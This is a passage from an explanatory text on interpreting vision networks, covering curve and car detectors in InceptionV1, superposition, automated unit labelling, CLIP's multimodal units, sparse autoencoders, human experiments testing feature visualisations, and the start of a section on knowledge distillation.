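Part of this progression follows from the network's design. A unit in layer 3a has too small a receptive field to respond to a whole dog, however long the network trains. But a large receptive field doesn't make a unit respond to objects, and some units in 4e still respond to textures such as bread and cauliflower. The network learned to detect wheels and snouts through training, which optimised it only to predict the correct class.

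The progression also breaks down in 5b, close to the network's output, where the units no longer seem to correspond to particular ideas. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), Olah estimated that of some 10,000 units (a broader count than the 5,000 channels in *Learned Features*), his group understood about 3,000 quite well. The share was much higher in the early layers, at about 80%.

Fifteen units in layer 3a each respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth shading on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes them as a feature that the researchers would not have predicted, which is some evidence against the worry that people who look at thousands of pictures may find only what they expect. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, suggest that these units help to find the outlines of objects against an out-of-focus background.

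### Testing a curve detector

The best-studied units in InceptionV1 are ten in layer 3b that each respond to curves at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines one of them, unit 379, in particular detail.

Activation maximisation always produces a curve for this unit, even with a diversity term. But many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, so someone who saw only those might call it a clock detector. To include images with weaker activations, Nick Cammarata took a fixed number from each band of activation and labelled more than 800 of them without seeing the activations. The labels matched the activations well. Strong activations came from clear curves at the preferred orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation inhibited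 the unit most.

Strong activations are rare, though. The unit outputs zero in 89% of cases, and most of its other outputs are small. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation by how often it occurs. If a unit outputs 10 in 90 cases and 450 in two, for example, both groups contribute 900 to its total output. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's output. The researchers attribute the rest to misfires and to curves too subtle for the person labelling to notice. As evidence, they made pictures of what had activated the unit in each image, and many contain faint curves. But they made the pictures from the earlier units that feed the curve detector, many of which respond to lines and curves themselves, so the pictures might show curves even where the unit had misfired.

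Two further experiments did not depend on anyone's reading of a picture. In the first, the group rotated photographs that activate one curve detector and recorded the responses of the whole family. As a photograph turned, the first unit's activation fell away in a bell shape and the unit for the next orientation took over. (Researchers call a plot of such responses a tuning curve.)

In the second experiment, a program drew curves with varied orientations and radii. The best of them raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset, and changing their colour or brightness made little difference. Two straight lines meeting at an angle activated the unit less, but the activation rose as the program rounded the corner. The drawn curves had no clock hands or numerals around them, so these results are better evidence than any photograph that the unit responds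 to the curve itself.

The same tests exposed some flaws. Straight edges within a narrow range of orientations partially activate the unit. Barely visible changes to a curve can shift the activation by several standard deviations. The family also has two large gaps in the range of orientations it covers, and units that respond to two different orientations help fill them.

Other researchers had found something similar in AlexNet. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* reports that some of the network's units had shape preferences like those of cells in V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex. The researchers tested the network with 362 shapes that neuroscientists had used to study V4.

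### How the weights build a curve

Tuning curves describe what a unit does without explaining how the network does it. For that, Olah and colleagues turned to the weights. Layer 3a contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5×5 grid of weights connects each of them to each curve detector in 3b. If the two prefer similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve. With invented numbers, the grid for two detectors of arches might be

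```
-1   2   2   2  -1
 2  -1  -1  -1   2
 0   0   0   0   0
 0   0   0   0   0
 0   0   0   0   0
```

An arch that activates the early detector at all five positive positions adds 5 × 2 = 10 to the later unit's sum. A straight line along the top row would add only 4, even if the early detector responded as strongly to lines as to curves. The grids from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along the curve, so an upside-down arch lowers the sum. In the real network, the pattern of weights rotates with the units' preferred orientation.

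Olah and colleagues also found that later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors, as one would expect. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their account of how the original works. Its units responded to synthetic curves much as the original units do, across a range of radii and orientations.

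This is stronger evidence than any picture of a curve, because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced units that behave differently. It shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 computes nothing else with these units, since *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights whose role is unknown. A match on synthetic curves also doesn't show how well the two sets of units agree on photographs.

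The group also found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a 50-layer ResNet, but calls this evidence anecdotal. If the finding holds for more networks, separately trained networks share combinations of filters as well as the individual filter shapes found in depthwise networks.

### The car detector

The same method works higher up the network. One unit in layer 4c responds to cars, and *Zoom In* traces it to units in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window unit are positive in the upper part of the grid and negative in the lower part, while those from the wheel unit are the reverse. The weights from the car-body unit are strongest near the bottom.

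Suppose a window in the top half of the image or a wheel in the bottom half adds 3 to the car unit's score, and either part in the wrong half subtracts 2. An upright car then scores 6 from these two parts, and an upside-down car scores −4. Anyone can test this prediction from the weights by turning a photograph upside down. An image of the input that most activates the unit may show wheels below windows, but it can't show how much a misplaced wheel lowers the score.

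The car unit connects to a number of units in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs. The network spreads the information that a car is present over these units, and that layer has no unit just for cars.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The standard example is unit 55 in layer 4e. The diversity term described in the previous section produced images of cats, foxes and cars for this unit. The images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the unit doesn't seem to respond to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

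Olah and colleagues explain such units by superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has units by giving each thing a pattern across several units. Suppose four units represent six things, each by activating a different pair:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| boat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
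| chair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| tree | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to cars, dogs and lamps. A unit in the next layer can still recognise cars with the weights (1, 1, −1, −1). A car produces a sum of 2, a tree produces −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and everything else produces 0. Similar weights can detect each of the five other things. The scheme fails when a car and a tree appear together, because all four units then output 1 and the car detector's sum is 0. Superposition therefore works best for things that seldom appear in the same image. In larger layers, the number of patterns that interfere only slightly with one another can far exceed the number of units.

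The car circuit supports this account because the network had a separate car unit in 4c, so it could already tell cars from dogs before it mixed the car signal into dog units. The idea that it mixes them to save units for more important tasks is still a conjecture. Testing it would require showing that the network performs worse when it has to keep cars and dogs in separate units.

Superposition makes it risky to give each unit one label. The label "dog" may correctly describe the strongest response of a unit in the layer after 4c, but ablating that unit could also impair the recognition of cars. Superposition also makes connections harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

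Researchers therefore usually study directions, which are combinations of units, instead of single units. In the table of six things, no unit responds only to cars, but the direction (1, 1, −1, −1) does. However, a layer has infinitely many directions, and only some of them mean anything. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* stated that researchers had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

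### Naming units by measurement

One way to make labels less dependent on a researcher's impression is to calculate them. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues used a large set of images in which people had marked the areas showing each of about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For every unit, a program enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and keeps the positions with the highest 0.5% of activations. It then compares this area M with the area L that people marked for a concept, using the overlap score from the pets example (intersection over union), applied to areas:

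IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

If the unit is highly active over 100 pixels, the dogs cover 300, and the two areas overlap on 80, then IoU = 80 / (100 + 300 − 80) = 0.25. The program adds up the areas over the whole dataset and names the unit after the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

That threshold is low. If a unit's active area and the concept each cover 100 pixels, they pass with only 8 pixels in common, since 8/192 is 0.042, even though 92% of the active area lies outside the concept. Names also have to come from the list of concepts. The program associates one unit in layer 3b of InceptionV1 most closely with cats, but the unit appears to detect whiskers that point left.

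Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested how well units named after objects detect those objects. The units often failed to respond to the object and often responded when it was absent. Different measures of selectivity also gave divergent estimates for the same units in AlexNet. Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their conclusion is sound if "object detector" means a unit that can detect the object alone. A unit that helps detect an object only in combination with several others would fail their test but could still help the network to recognise the object.

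In *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi measured this sharing. For each concept, they trained a set of weights, one per filter, and used the weighted sum of the feature maps to mark where the concept appears:

M(position) = σ(Σ_k w_k A_k(position))

Here A_k is the feature map of filter k, after the same kind of thresholding as in *Network Dissection*, and σ maps the sum to the range 0 to 1. Most concepts needed several filters, and a single filter often helped with several concepts, as superposition would predict. The weights w are a direction in activation space, so Net2Vec can also find the direction for a concept chosen in advance. However, the weights only show that a layer contains information about the concept, not that the network uses it.

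On the other hand, units are more than arbitrary axes. *Feature Visualization* reports that Bau, Zhou and colleagues found single units match human concepts more often than random directions do. There should be no such difference if networks spread all their information evenly over the units.

Later methods replaced the marked areas with language. Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect (2022) compares a unit's activations over many images with scores from OpenAI's CLIP for how well each image matches each word in a long list. MILAN (2022), by Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, generates a phrase describing the image regions that activate a unit most strongly, so it can produce a label such as "whiskers" that nobody listed in advance. Both methods are much faster than labelling by hand. But MILAN depends on those strongly activating regions, and a fluent phrase may describe only the most obvious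 of a unit's meanings.

### Multimodal units in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found unusually abstract units in a convolutional version of CLIP. Unit 244 in the second-to-last layer responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character, spiders and images of the word "spider". They compare it with a person detector in InceptionV1 that responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn ones. They called units like 244 multimodal after cells in the human brain, one of which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

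Like polysemantic units, these units respond to several unlike images, but the images share a subject. OpenAI's announcement reported that most units in this version of CLIP were readily interpretable. The researchers also used the units to predict mistakes. One unit responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", so they predicted that writing those characters on a photograph of a dog would push CLIP's answer towards "piggy bank", and it did. The experiment supports the unit's label better than a set of matching pictures would, much as the baseball patch supported a reading of the activation atlas. The units also revealed biases. For example, a unit for the Middle East was associated with terrorism.

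Labelling every unit would still have missed some of what CLIP had learned. CLIP could often identify a photograph as coming from San Francisco, and sometimes from a particular neighbourhood, but the researchers found no unit for the city. They also could not attribute the identification to a combination of units for "California" and "city". They suspected that the information was encoded as a direction in activation space, or as something more complicated.

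### Sparse features in vision models

Net2Vec requires the concepts to be chosen in advance, whereas sparse autoencoders learn their own dictionary of directions. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network studied in the Circuits articles. She found curve features at orientations where the original family of curve detectors had gaps, and tested them with the same kind of synthetic curves. The network could therefore detect those orientations, but it used combinations of units that the unit-by-unit search had missed.

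Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the two single ones strengthened. This would be expected if the original unit were a mixture, but it also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the work a very early report, and it presents selected examples rather than a count of how many units separate cleanly.

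*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers a way to measure the improvement on a larger scale. A second vision network, DINOv2, supplies the similarity s between every pair of images. The score for a unit is an average of these similarities in which a pair counts more if the unit responds strongly to both images:

score = Σ rₙₘ sₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ, with rₙₘ = ãₙ ãₘ

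Here ã is the activation rescaled to run from 0 to 1. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, but a unit active for 1% of images could then score at most about 0.0001, so the high reported scores must come from a weighted average.) If a unit gives 1 for each of two photographs of parrots and 0.1 for a ruler, and the similarities are 0.9 between the parrots and 0 for the other pairs, its score is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75.

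In each of five layers of a CLIP vision transformer, the best raw unit scored 0.01. The best feature of a standard autoencoder with the same number of entries scored between 0.57 and 0.73. With 64 times as many entries, the best feature scored 1.00 in every layer. When asked which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing, people chose the higher-scoring set 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the difference in scores was largest.

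The gap between 0.01 and 1.00 probably exaggerates the improvement. Raw units in these layers can be negative, so if one ranges from −3 to 3, an image that gives 0 has a rescaled activation of 0.5. Nearly every pair of images then counts, which pulls the score towards the average for unrelated images even if the unit's top examples all show parrots. A sparse feature outputs zero for most images, and those images don't count. The figures are also maximum scores, and a larger dictionary has more chances of containing a high-scoring feature. A feature that responds only to two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.

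The researchers also intervened on the model, which avoids these problems. They used LLaVA, which passes the output of CLIP's vision encoder to a language model. When they fixed one sparse feature at a chosen value in every part of the image, they could make LLaVA's answers mention the feature's concept or leave it out, without changing the language model. This shows that the feature has some effect on what the system writes, which no set of matching photographs could establish.

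Sparse features have also complicated the account of CLIP as a network of multimodal units. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025) trained autoencoders on the shared image-caption space of CLIP and three similar models. Most features were active almost only for images or almost only for text. This is consistent with the discovery of the Spider-Man unit, which is in CLIP's image encoder and receives the word "spider" as an image of the written word. Many of the features specific to images or text also appear to carry meaning common to both. The study found pairs of features, one for images and one for text, that respond to matching images and captions and point in similar directions.

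The separation may come partly from adding the autoencoder after CLIP has finished training. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead makes CLIP's representations sparse while the network learns to match images with captions. The resulting features stay multimodal, and the network remains competitive on other tasks. Because these features are the network's own representations, they don't depend on how faithfully a separate autoencoder reconstructs them. But they belong to a new network, so they can't be used to determine what the units of the original CLIP do.

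*Beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes classifying CLIP's sparse features by "information scope" as well as by meaning, and measures scope with a Contextual Dependency Score. Two features correctly labelled "wheel" could still differ in how much they depend on the rest of the image.

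## Do the images explain the units? Tests with people and with models

The researchers who studied InceptionV1's units could check each picture against weights, photographs and drawn curves. But if a picture explains a unit, someone who sees only the picture should be able to predict how the unit responds to new images. Several experiments have measured how well people do this.

### Choosing between two photographs

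Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used a forced-choice task. One side of the screen shows nine reference images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1, and the other side shows nine that activate it least. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the channel's range. The participant picks the one that activates the channel more, and would be right 50% of the time by guessing.

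The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, but did little better than chance without references. They were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average.

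Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 82% corresponds to knowing the answer 64% of the time, and 92% to knowing it 84% of the time. People therefore learned a good deal from the synthetic images, but they learned more from the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline.

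A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, found no significant difference between experts and people with no experience of such networks. With one strongly activating image as the only reference, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. With the full display of 18 images, it was 91% and 72%. The result for photographs hardly changed from the first experiment, but the result for synthetic images fell by ten points. The usefulness of synthetic images may depend more on the choice of channels than that of photographs does, although hand-picked channels were only slightly easier than random ones in the first experiment.

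Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how networks behave on natural inputs. That seems right, but participants can also succeed by matching something that merely appears alongside what activates the channel. If a channel responds to grass and its top nine photographs all show cows in fields, someone who takes it for a cow detector will still pick the photograph of a cow in a field. Advocates of synthetic images claim that these images avoid this confusion, because ascent adds only what raises the activation.

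### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. A person who believes that the grass channel detects cows should now pick the wrong copy when one square covers the cow and the other covers the grass.

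The experiment recruited 323 crowd workers, and the analysis covers 50 in each of five groups, plus two of the researchers. One group saw synthetic reference images, another saw natural ones, and a third saw five photographs and four synthetic images. The fourth saw photographs blurred except for the patch that mattered most to the channel, and the fifth saw no references.

Participants without references were right 60% of the time, perhaps because some squares obviously hid very little, such as a patch of blue sky. Participants with synthetic images were right 67% of the time, and those with other kinds of reference 66% to 67%. By the formula above, synthetic images raised the share of known answers modestly, from 20% to 34%. Ordinary photographs gave nearly the same gain.

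Even the blurred photographs, which point directly to the important patch, were no better, so the task may have limited everyone's performance. A large square can cover several things, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that the difficulty varied with the unit, the photograph and how much the covered patch mattered. The experiment might have missed a small causal advantage for synthetic images, but it is evidence against one large enough for an ordinary viewer to notice.

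### Do larger and newer networks help?

InceptionV1 has only 6.8 million parameters (weights and biases). Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since they have more units and so less need to use one unit for several purposes. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by repeating the forced-choice task on nine networks. The largest, a ConvNeXt, had 89 million parameters. Some networks were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and others on 400 million images with captions. The full dataset contains more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

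With photographs as references, people scored about 80% whichever network the units came from. Their scores were slightly lower for ConvNeXt and a vision transformer than for InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old. Synthetic images again helped less than photographs in every network, and there were signs that they helped least in the most accurate classifiers. Synthetic images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples were significantly more useful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, as one would expect if that training removes some of the directions in which ascent produces noise. Photographs were still far more useful.

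Changing the test images affected accuracy much more than any change of network. The two photographs in the original task come from the extreme ends of a unit's range. For two networks, the researchers instead took the more strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile, so that it still activated the unit more than 99% of images do. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. Natural references became even less useful at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that were easiest in the original task were not reliably the easiest in the harder versions.

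Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder task is fair because the units' activations form a single smooth peak rather than separate groups. But a single peak can still mix different kinds of image. The invented unit described earlier responds strongly to dog faces and weakly to flowers. If its responses to each varied enough, the two ranges of activation would merge into one smooth curve. Participants who had studied only dog faces would then fail on the flowers because their reference images had not included any.

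### Replacing the participants with a program

The 2023 team estimated that testing people on all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. A program can replace the human participants if it has a good measure of how similar two images look to a person. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that a simple version of such a program produced results that agreed with people's for the early layers of a ResNet-50.

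In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced the Machine Interpretability Score. It uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that its developers had tuned to human judgements. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating references, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two test photographs. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

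p = σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1 and α controls how confident the program is. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and q⁻ has 0.2 and 0.4. The expression in square brackets is 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5, and with α = 6 the probability is σ(3), or about 95%. A unit's score is the average over 20 such tasks. (The paper gives α as 0.16, but multiplying by that could never raise p above 0.66, far below the scores it reports. The published value probably divides the bracket, which is close to multiplying by 6.)

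Across the units that people had already judged, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Noise in the human data would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. When results were averaged by network, the correlation was 0.98. For a better test, the researchers turned to units that nobody had judged yet and used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest in each of two networks. They gave these to 236 new participants, whose accuracy was close to the predicted values.

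This measure allowed Zimmermann and colleagues to examine more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. InceptionV1 scored highest, so the Circuits researchers had been studying an unusually favourable case. Much of the variation between networks came from the share of units that were almost impossible to interpret. Better classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5, so the earlier finding of no benefit from scale now looks slightly optimistic. Wider layers tended to score higher, which would fit the idea that extra units reduce the need for superposition.

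But the score measures only whether similar-looking images activate a unit. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its random units respond to colour. The score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that simple detectors, which people recognise easily, form first and that more complex ones later replace them. If so, the score could fall while the network learns more useful features. A unit like the Spider-Man unit in CLIP could also score poorly if the program rates a costume and a written word as dissimilar, even though a person can name what they share.

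In an exploratory comparison, the same work found no systematic difference between a vision layer's units and sparse-autoencoder features, whereas the monosemanticity score in the previous section rose enormously after a similar change. Since the two measures disagree this much, a large gain on one of them is weak evidence that people will understand the features better. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses four automatic measures: how clear a unit's examples are, how many distinct meanings they contain, how similar two units' concepts are, and how redundant a set of concepts is. User studies compared some of these with human perception.

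### Right answers by elimination

Participants in the forced-choice task also see images that do not activate the unit, so they can choose correctly by working out what does not activate it. This flaw affects the human scores and any automatic measure fitted to them. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000. These images give almost no information about what activates the unit, yet participants scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer.

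In the 2023 experiment, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's new baseline and find the order reversed, with the transformer 27 points above its baseline and the ResNet 23. The ResNet's higher baseline also left less room for improvement, so another reasonable correction is to calculate the share of the remaining gap that the real references closed. For the ResNet this is (83 − 60)/(100 − 60), or about 57%, and the transformer's share is also about 57%. The control shows that small differences between networks in the older studies are unreliable, but it does not establish which network is easier to interpret.

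The comparison of synthetic with natural references is less prone to this problem, because both came from the same network. Some of the 82% and 92% accuracy may still reflect elimination, and three of Borowski and colleagues' participants mentioned that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong option. Participants see a synthetic image made with MACO, nine top photographs and heat maps of where the feature is active. They then either click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph or describe the feature in their own words. A click scores 0.5 at a spot with average activation and 1 at the peak. If the average activation lies at the map's 80th percentile, a click at the 90th percentile is halfway from average to peak and scores 0.75.

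The researchers applied both tasks to sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images, and four were foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. The results come from 377 participants:

| Network | Click score (× 100) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
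| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, a network of the same size trained on labels. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, though its features had the lowest click score and the least agreement. Confidence was therefore a poor basis for ranking the networks.

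The researchers selected the features most important for classifying ImageNet photographs, which may favour the label-trained networks because foundation models also learn to represent much else. Across the six networks, scores did not rise with performance on other tasks, but they were higher where features were active in small, compact regions. The scoring alone doesn't explain this, because guessing scores lower on compact features. Random clicks would score only 0.35 in the example with the average at the 80th percentile. Six networks are too few to say much about causes, and because participants saw synthetic images, photographs and heat maps together, it is unclear from the scores which of these helped.

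### Do synthetic images take the same path through the network?

People can fail to learn from an accurate picture, so poor scores do not prove that the pictures are wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined the pictures without relying on viewers. They showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. They then looked for a similar mismatch in an unaltered InceptionV1.

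They used units in the last layer because each of these has a known job, recognising one class. If the synthetic image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units along the way as photographs of cats. For each layer, the researchers therefore ranked the activations produced by one image, did the same for another image, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They put the results on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes:

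score = (r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

For example, if the correlation were 0.5 between two cats and 0.3 between a cat and an aeroplane, a synthetic cat whose correlation with real cats was 0.32 would score 0.1.

Through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the scores were near zero. The synthetic cat was about as similar to real cats as pictures of flowers or pizza were. Similarity rose in the last third. Some rise was likely there, because the ascent had adjusted the image to activate a unit at the end of the network, and the last layers feed that unit most directly. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level details may differ, but argue that a good visualisation should resemble photographs in the middle layers, where units respond to complex patterns and parts of objects.

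The researchers conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural ones, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. Photographs of the same class share backgrounds as well as objects, and the comparison counts every unit in a layer, including those that respond to carpets and grass. A synthetic image that showed only the features that matter for "cat" would be less similar to the photographs because it lacks these backgrounds. The researchers could test whether this explains the low similarity by comparing only the units that contribute to the class score. Still, backgrounds alone are unlikely to explain a similarity close to zero across so many layers, and such a low similarity makes the synthetic image a poor guide to what happens in those layers when the network processes a photograph of a cat.

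The check covers only class units and the 2017 method. VITAL, a later method, should do better, largely because it matches activations in several layers to those of real photographs. Passing the check would not establish that VITAL's images show the right features, and Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient.

### How much a maximum reveals about a function

A perfect ascent would find the input that activates a unit most, and a perfect descent would find the one that activates it least. Geirhos and colleagues asked what a viewer could deduce from these two inputs and the unit's activation on each. They treated the unit as a function f of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let the viewer use any rule to predict its activation on other images.

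A viewer can always guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that for many kinds of function no rule can guarantee anything better. Whatever rule D the viewer chooses, there is a function f′ of the same kind, with the same maximum and minimum in the same places, for which

max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

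Suppose a unit with one input has an activation of 0 when the input is 0 and 1 when the input is 1. The activation might rise steeply just after 0 or stay low until just before 1, so its value at 0.5 could be close to either extreme. A viewer who knows that the function is a straight line can infer that the value at 0.5 is 0.5. With two inputs, knowing that the function is linear is not enough. The functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

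| What the viewer knows about the function | Guaranteed prediction of its value? | Guaranteed to tell whether it is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no |
| it is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its errors on data | no | no |
| it consists of flat pieces, as a ReLU network does | no | no |
| it is monotonic, or convex (bowl-shaped) | no | no |
| it cannot change faster than a known rate | no | only if the rate is low |
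| it is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | no | no |
| it is a straight line in one input | yes | yes |
| it is constant | yes | yes |

The result depends on what the viewer receives. In the theorem, the viewer gets only the extremes within a box of allowed pixel values, and both functions above peak in the same corner of that box. Ascent with a penalty on the image's length, as in the earlier two-pixel example, would give (0.9, 0.1) for one function and (0.1, 0.9) for the other, so a viewer could tell the functions apart. The penalty solves the problem for weighted sums, but deep units are not weighted sums.

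The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed for the worst function of each kind on its worst input, which may be static that no camera would record. The theorem is compatible with 82% accuracy on photographs, because real units may behave more regularly than it requires. A viewer who relies on that regularity is using outside knowledge about the unit, and would need to test whether the regularity holds.

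### What the defence can still claim

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. Its defenders say the images suggest hypotheses and help separate the causes of a unit's activation from things that merely occur with them in photographs. They also say researchers should combine the images with other evidence.

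The experiments give the causal claim little support, at least for people who only look at the pictures. Synthetic images did no better than photographs in the occlusion task, which Zimmermann and colleagues had designed so that knowledge of causes would help. Showing both kinds together didn't help either, so the advice to combine evidence has to mean more than putting photographs beside synthetic images.

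The experiments do little to undermine the use of images as a source of hypotheses, because none of them measured how often a picture gives a researcher a correct idea that photographs alone would have missed. The curve detector that looked like a clock detector when judged from photographs alone may be one such case, but the best evidence that it detects curves came from later experiments, not the picture. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend synthetic images for exploration, though not for confirming an explanation. However, checking an idea from a picture takes time, and the near-chance accuracy on less extreme photographs suggests that many ideas about a unit's everyday behaviour will be wrong.

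Most of these tests of synthetic images used the 2017 recipe or a close variant. MACO and the diffusion methods produce clearer pictures, but it is an open question whether people learn more from them. Clearer pictures could make people more confident without improving their predictions, as happened with DINOv2's features.

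## Training a readable model to copy a network

People learn little from pictures of single units, so it may be better not to explain a network through its individual units. Frosst and Hinton (2017) recommend this in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, arguing that a hidden unit is hard to understand in isolation because its effect depends on all the other units in its layer. They instead train a second model that gives similar outputs and is simple enough to read. This method, knowledge distillation, comes from engineering, where it is usually used to replace a large model with a small one that needs less computation.

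### Soft targets and temperature

In ordinary training, a photograph's label assigns 1 to the right class, such as "dog", and 0 to every other class. In distillation, the student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to the wrong classes.

1. Run the trained teacher on a set of inputs and save its class scores. The inputs don't need labels.
2. Divide the scores by a number T, the temperature, and apply softmax. The results are the soft targets.
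3. Run the student on the same inputs, divide its scores by the same T, and adjust the student to bring its probabilities closer to the soft targets.
4. After training, use the student at a temperature of 1.

For teacher scores v, the soft targets are

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

Suppose a photograph of a dog gets scores of 5 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "truck". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At a temperature of 5, they are about 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. The order stays the same, but the wrong classes now make up almost half of the target, and "cat" is clearly ahead of "truck".

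The extra information is therefore which mistakes are more reasonable for each image. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶ for "3" and 10⁻⁹ for "7", and another 2 for which these values are reversed. The probabilities show which 2 looks like a 3, but they are too small to affect training much. At a temperature of 5, they rise to about 6% and 1.6% of the probability for "2".

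When the true labels are available, the student usually trains on a weighted loss:

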